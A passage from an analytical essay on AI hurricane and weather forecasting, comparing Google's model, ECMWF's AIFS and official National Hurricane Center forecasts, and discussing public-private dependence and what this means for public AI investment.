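| American global model | 238 | 145 | 25.8 | 17.1 |
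| Simple rule based on past storms | 544 | 428 | 31.0 | 19.3 |

Google's claim of an extra day holds up well against ECMWF's physics-based model, whose two-day track error in the Atlantic was 121 kilometres. The gain over the official forecast was smaller. Human forecasters had an error of 123 kilometres at about 63 hours ahead, and Google's model had the same error roughly nine hours further ahead. In the eastern Pacific, the gain was about 15 hours. Google's model had no lead in forecasting wind three days ahead, and human forecasters were clearly better at this in the eastern Pacific.

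Google's lead in forecasting storm tracks grew in 2026. Lowry reports that up to 6 September, Google's track errors at five days were as much as 30% smaller than the official forecast's, while the two were about equally accurate on wind. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that in October, Google's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle for Hurricane Isaias from the start.

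Human forecasters still add something that an average error does not measure. According to Lowry, the forecasts from Google's model for Hurricane Lowell at first changed erratically from one run to the next. The center's forecasters prefer gradual changes, because officials cannot order an evacuation in the morning and cancel it in the afternoon. Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin (2025) show in *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* that the center's forecasters also predicted the strength of Hurricane Melissa, which devastated Jamaica in 2025, more accurately than nearly every model at nearly every range. They credit the new AI ensembles, among other improvements, with giving forecasters the confidence to predict such rapid strengthening.

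ECMWF may already have closed much of the gap. Its AI model, AIFS, did about as well as Google's on track in 2025, according to Lowry, so its main remaining weakness was wind. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes the correction introduced in August 2026. Without changing AIFS, ECMWF and Cambridge University trained a small second model on storms from 2016 to 2024 to predict its mistakes. For the storms of 2025, AIFS had forecast winds almost 29 knots too low on average, and the correction reduced this bias to about two knots. Counting misses in both directions, the corrected forecasts were still off by around 11 knots, too close to Google's error for the test to show which was better. A full season of live forecasts would be better evidence than this test on past storms.

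### Who did the measuring

Some of the people who scored Google's model also worked with Google on it. John Cangialosi and Jonathan Martinez co-wrote both the official report on 2025 and Google's hurricane paper. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the National Hurricane Center who calculated the 2026 figures that Lowry published, is also a co-author of Google's paper. This overlap makes an independent check desirable, but it isn't a strong reason to doubt the result. The center publishes its method and the storms' final positions, so anyone with the forecasts can repeat the calculation.

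Public agencies can also overrate their own work. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett encourages people to focus on the official forecast because it outperforms any individual model. By the National Hurricane Center's own figures, that was not true in 2025 for forecasts of Atlantic storm tracks up to three days ahead.

Claims from start-ups deserve more caution. In March 2025 WindBorne, the balloon company that sells readings to NOAA, reported that its AI model WeatherMesh-3 reduced errors by up to 37.7% compared with operational models. That July the Swiss company Jua reported that its model had beaten both ECMWF's main forecast and Microsoft's Aurora on wind, temperature and sunshine. Both companies did their own testing. WindBorne's 37.7% is also the best result from many combinations of variable and lead time, so the typical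 improvement must be smaller.

The claims may well be right, since Huawei and Google also began by scoring their own models, and ECMWF's tests later confirmed that Huawei's was competitive. But a customer can't tell which new claims such tests will confirm. A competition like ECMWF's AI Weather Quest, which covers forecasts several weeks ahead, would be useful for shorter ranges too.

### Hurricane Sandy and the American model

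Public forecasters had fallen behind before AI arrived, though in the best-known case the American weather service fell behind another public body, ECMWF. In October 2012, Hurricane Sandy moved north off the American coast and then turned west into New Jersey. ECMWF's model predicted the turn about a week ahead, while the American global model continued for several more days to predict that the storm would stay at sea.

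Critics such as Cliff Mass, a meteorologist at the University of Washington, had already warned that American forecasting lagged because the National Weather Service had too little computing power. After Sandy, Congress put about $25 million of disaster-relief money towards better forecasting equipment and computers, and the agency's main computer became more than ten times as powerful between 2013 and early 2016.

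In 2014 the meteorologist Nicholas Bassill reran the early Sandy forecasts with different components and found that much of the difference between the two models came from their formulas for thunderstorms, rather than from their grid resolution or starting data. More computing power alone would therefore probably not have been enough. An agency can have this kind of weakness for years even with enough money, so it helps to have someone else's forecast to compare.

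Defenders of public forecasting can fairly reply that the rivalry that exposed the weakness was between two public centres. Both had forecast the same storm, and members of Congress could see from the record which had been right. The National Weather Service later held its own contest between new designs for the core of its global model from two publicly funded laboratories. It chose one in 2016 and put it into service in 2019.

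The rivalry closed the gap in only some regions. ECMWF's model was still ahead in the Atlantic in the 2023 to 2025 seasons, while the American model was better in the eastern Pacific for forecasts four and five days ahead. A rival gives an agency a reason to improve, but the agency still needs the staff and the freedom to do it.

The companies added a different kind of pressure because they were willing to replace the method that every public centre used. American and European forecasters had competed for decades to write better physics-based models, but that rivalry had not produced a competitive AI model by 2022, although ERA5 had been available for three years. The companies also invested even though public forecasts were free, but Google makes most of its money from other things and could afford to give its forecasts away.

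### Each side depends on the other

Private AI weather models use observations that their developers mostly do not pay for, and a forecast can depend heavily on them. After ECMWF's successful forecast of Hurricane Sandy, Tony McNally and colleagues at the centre reran it without any data from polar-orbiting satellites, many of them American. The new forecast no longer gave useful warning four to five days before landfall that Sandy would hit New Jersey.

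The observing system costs far more than the AI model that depends on it. NOAA's reduced plan for its next geostationary satellites averages about $370 million a year, enough to pay for roughly 30,000 training runs like the final one for AIFS. No company has much reason to pay for a satellite whose data its competitors will also get. If governments stop paying, as they did for some American balloon launches in 2025, both private and public forecasts get worse.

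Companies give something valuable back, though it doesn't pay for satellites. Google's engineers developed their hurricane model with scientists from the National Hurricane Center and Colorado State University, as Michigan Public (2025) reports, and the center gets the forecasts. In August 2026 Google also published the model's code and weights for anyone to build on.

Public forecasters have come to rely on Google. The National Hurricane Center uses Google's model in its consensus. It also has an agreement to work with the company on its models, including a successor to the current one, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). NOAA's own AI models started from Google's weights, and NOAA plans to run its forecasts in Google's cloud.

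Suppose Google withdrew its live hurricane forecasts. The center could run the published version itself, and this would be surprisingly cheap. One 15-day forecast takes about a minute on one of Google's chips, so 1,000 forecasts four times a day would need about 67 chip-hours:

1,000 × 4 / 60 ≈ 67

Even at $5 per chip-hour, that comes to around $120,000 a year. But the center would lose access to improvements. By September 2026 Google was showing forecasts from an experimental WeatherNext 3, while the weights it had released in August were for earlier versions.

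ECMWF is in a stronger position because it trained AIFS itself and employs people who can do it again. NOAA could do the same at modest cost. It could also reduce its dependence by agreeing with Google now that the company will release the weights of any model the center uses, perhaps a year after the center starts using it.

### A public base with competition on top

*Perils and opportunities of AI for public climate services* (Larosa, Calmanti and colleagues, 2026) recommends making this division of labour deliberate. The paper covers climate services rather than daily forecasts; these services supply information for decisions such as where to build flood defences. It calls the providers of basic data and projections upstream, and those that tailor the results for banks, farmers or cities downstream. In the European Union, public institutions already dominate upstream, and private firms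 are concentrated downstream.

One proposal is to keep core data and early warnings on public infrastructure and leave tailored services to competing firms. Its supporters argue that European policy has largely secured open data but neglected the private models, chips and cloud services on which downstream firms depend. A company could change its terms or raise its prices after those firms had built products on its model.

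To compare the risks and opportunities of AI, the four researchers scored 72 items on data, models and infrastructure from 1 (minor) to 4 (irreversible harm or transformation). Opportunities averaged 2.56 and risks 2.25. Opportunities exceeded risks most for the upstream model, by a total of 3.42 points over six categories, compared with 1.25 for upstream data. Among downstream economic risks, dependence on companies' closed models scored 3.25 and unsettled liability for AI errors scored 3.

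These numbers are weak evidence. The four authors gave the scores themselves, and three of them had presented a conference paper that year called *Climate Services as Public Infrastructure*. Private providers might have scored a public model very differently.

The four did not agree much either. Their agreement was 0.25 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Larosa and colleagues call this moderate, but the guideline they cite requires at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions. They also report a figure of 0.90, which is high mainly because every risk had to get a negative number and every opportunity a positive one. The averages are more reliable than any one person's scores, but some findings are still fragile. For example, economic risks outweighed economic opportunities downstream by a total of 0.75 points, and changing three of the two dozen individual scores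 by one point each would have removed the difference.

The paper's description of who depends on whom is more useful than its scores. The paper favors a public model, and this fits the history better than it first appears to. If the data is already open, the next improvement may have to come from something other than open data.

### Was it the data or the model?

In AI weather forecasting, companies built on public data. Huawei, Google and Nvidia started from 40 years of ECMWF's output rather than its model code, and many developers could use the same record at once. Public scores also helped, because a newcomer could show that its forecasts were better without anyone's permission.

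ECMWF made ERA5 by running observations through its own model, so a centre that only collected thermometer readings could not have produced it. The starting conditions for each day's AI forecasts also come from physics-based models. A public model can therefore be worth paying for because of the data it produces, even when a private model makes the better forecast. Physics-based models also provide a check on AI forecasts of storms more extreme than any in the record.

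Protein research followed a similar course. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, an open archive that scientists had been filling since 1971. A contest held every two years since 1994 tested such programs on unpublished structures, and AlphaFold 2's result in 2020 convinced biologists that it worked. Public money had paid for most of the measurements and supported the contest, but it had not paid for the winning model.

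In weather forecasting, governments had paid for the expensive part, the observations, and companies added a cheap model. With language models, the expensive part is training and running the model, which costs billions. Most of the text already existed and the companies collected much of it themselves, so a free public collection of ordinary web text would save a leading developer very little.

Public spending on training data would do more where companies are unlikely to produce the data or would each keep it to themselves. Recordings and transcripts in neglected languages are one example. Another is scientific measurements in a consistent format, which could do for materials or crop diseases what ERA5 did for weather. Expert-checked answers to medical or legal questions would help too, though a public body should keep some of them secret for testing. Evaluation costs much less than training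 a frontier model, and every developer and customer can use the results.

In fields like these, public computing power can support many projects. The 10 million chip-hours set aside for OpenEuroLLM, the European language-model project, would cover more than 2,000 training runs like the one for AIFS. Most such projects would fail, but a single researcher with one chip produced one of the first competitive AI weather models, so many groups with small grants would have a real chance of finding something a large institution has missed. A frontier language model needs far more computing power than these grants could provide.

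On this evidence, a government that mainly wants innovation should put data and evaluation first, then computing time for outside researchers, and a general-purpose public model last. It should still pay for a small team that can train models. NOAA was able to turn GraphCast into an American forecasting system within about two years of its release because it had people who knew how to adapt it. ECMWF gained much more independence, but that took a four-year, £8.4 million programme. A comparable team for language models could adapt the best open-weight model to public needs and tell officials when a company's claims were wrong.
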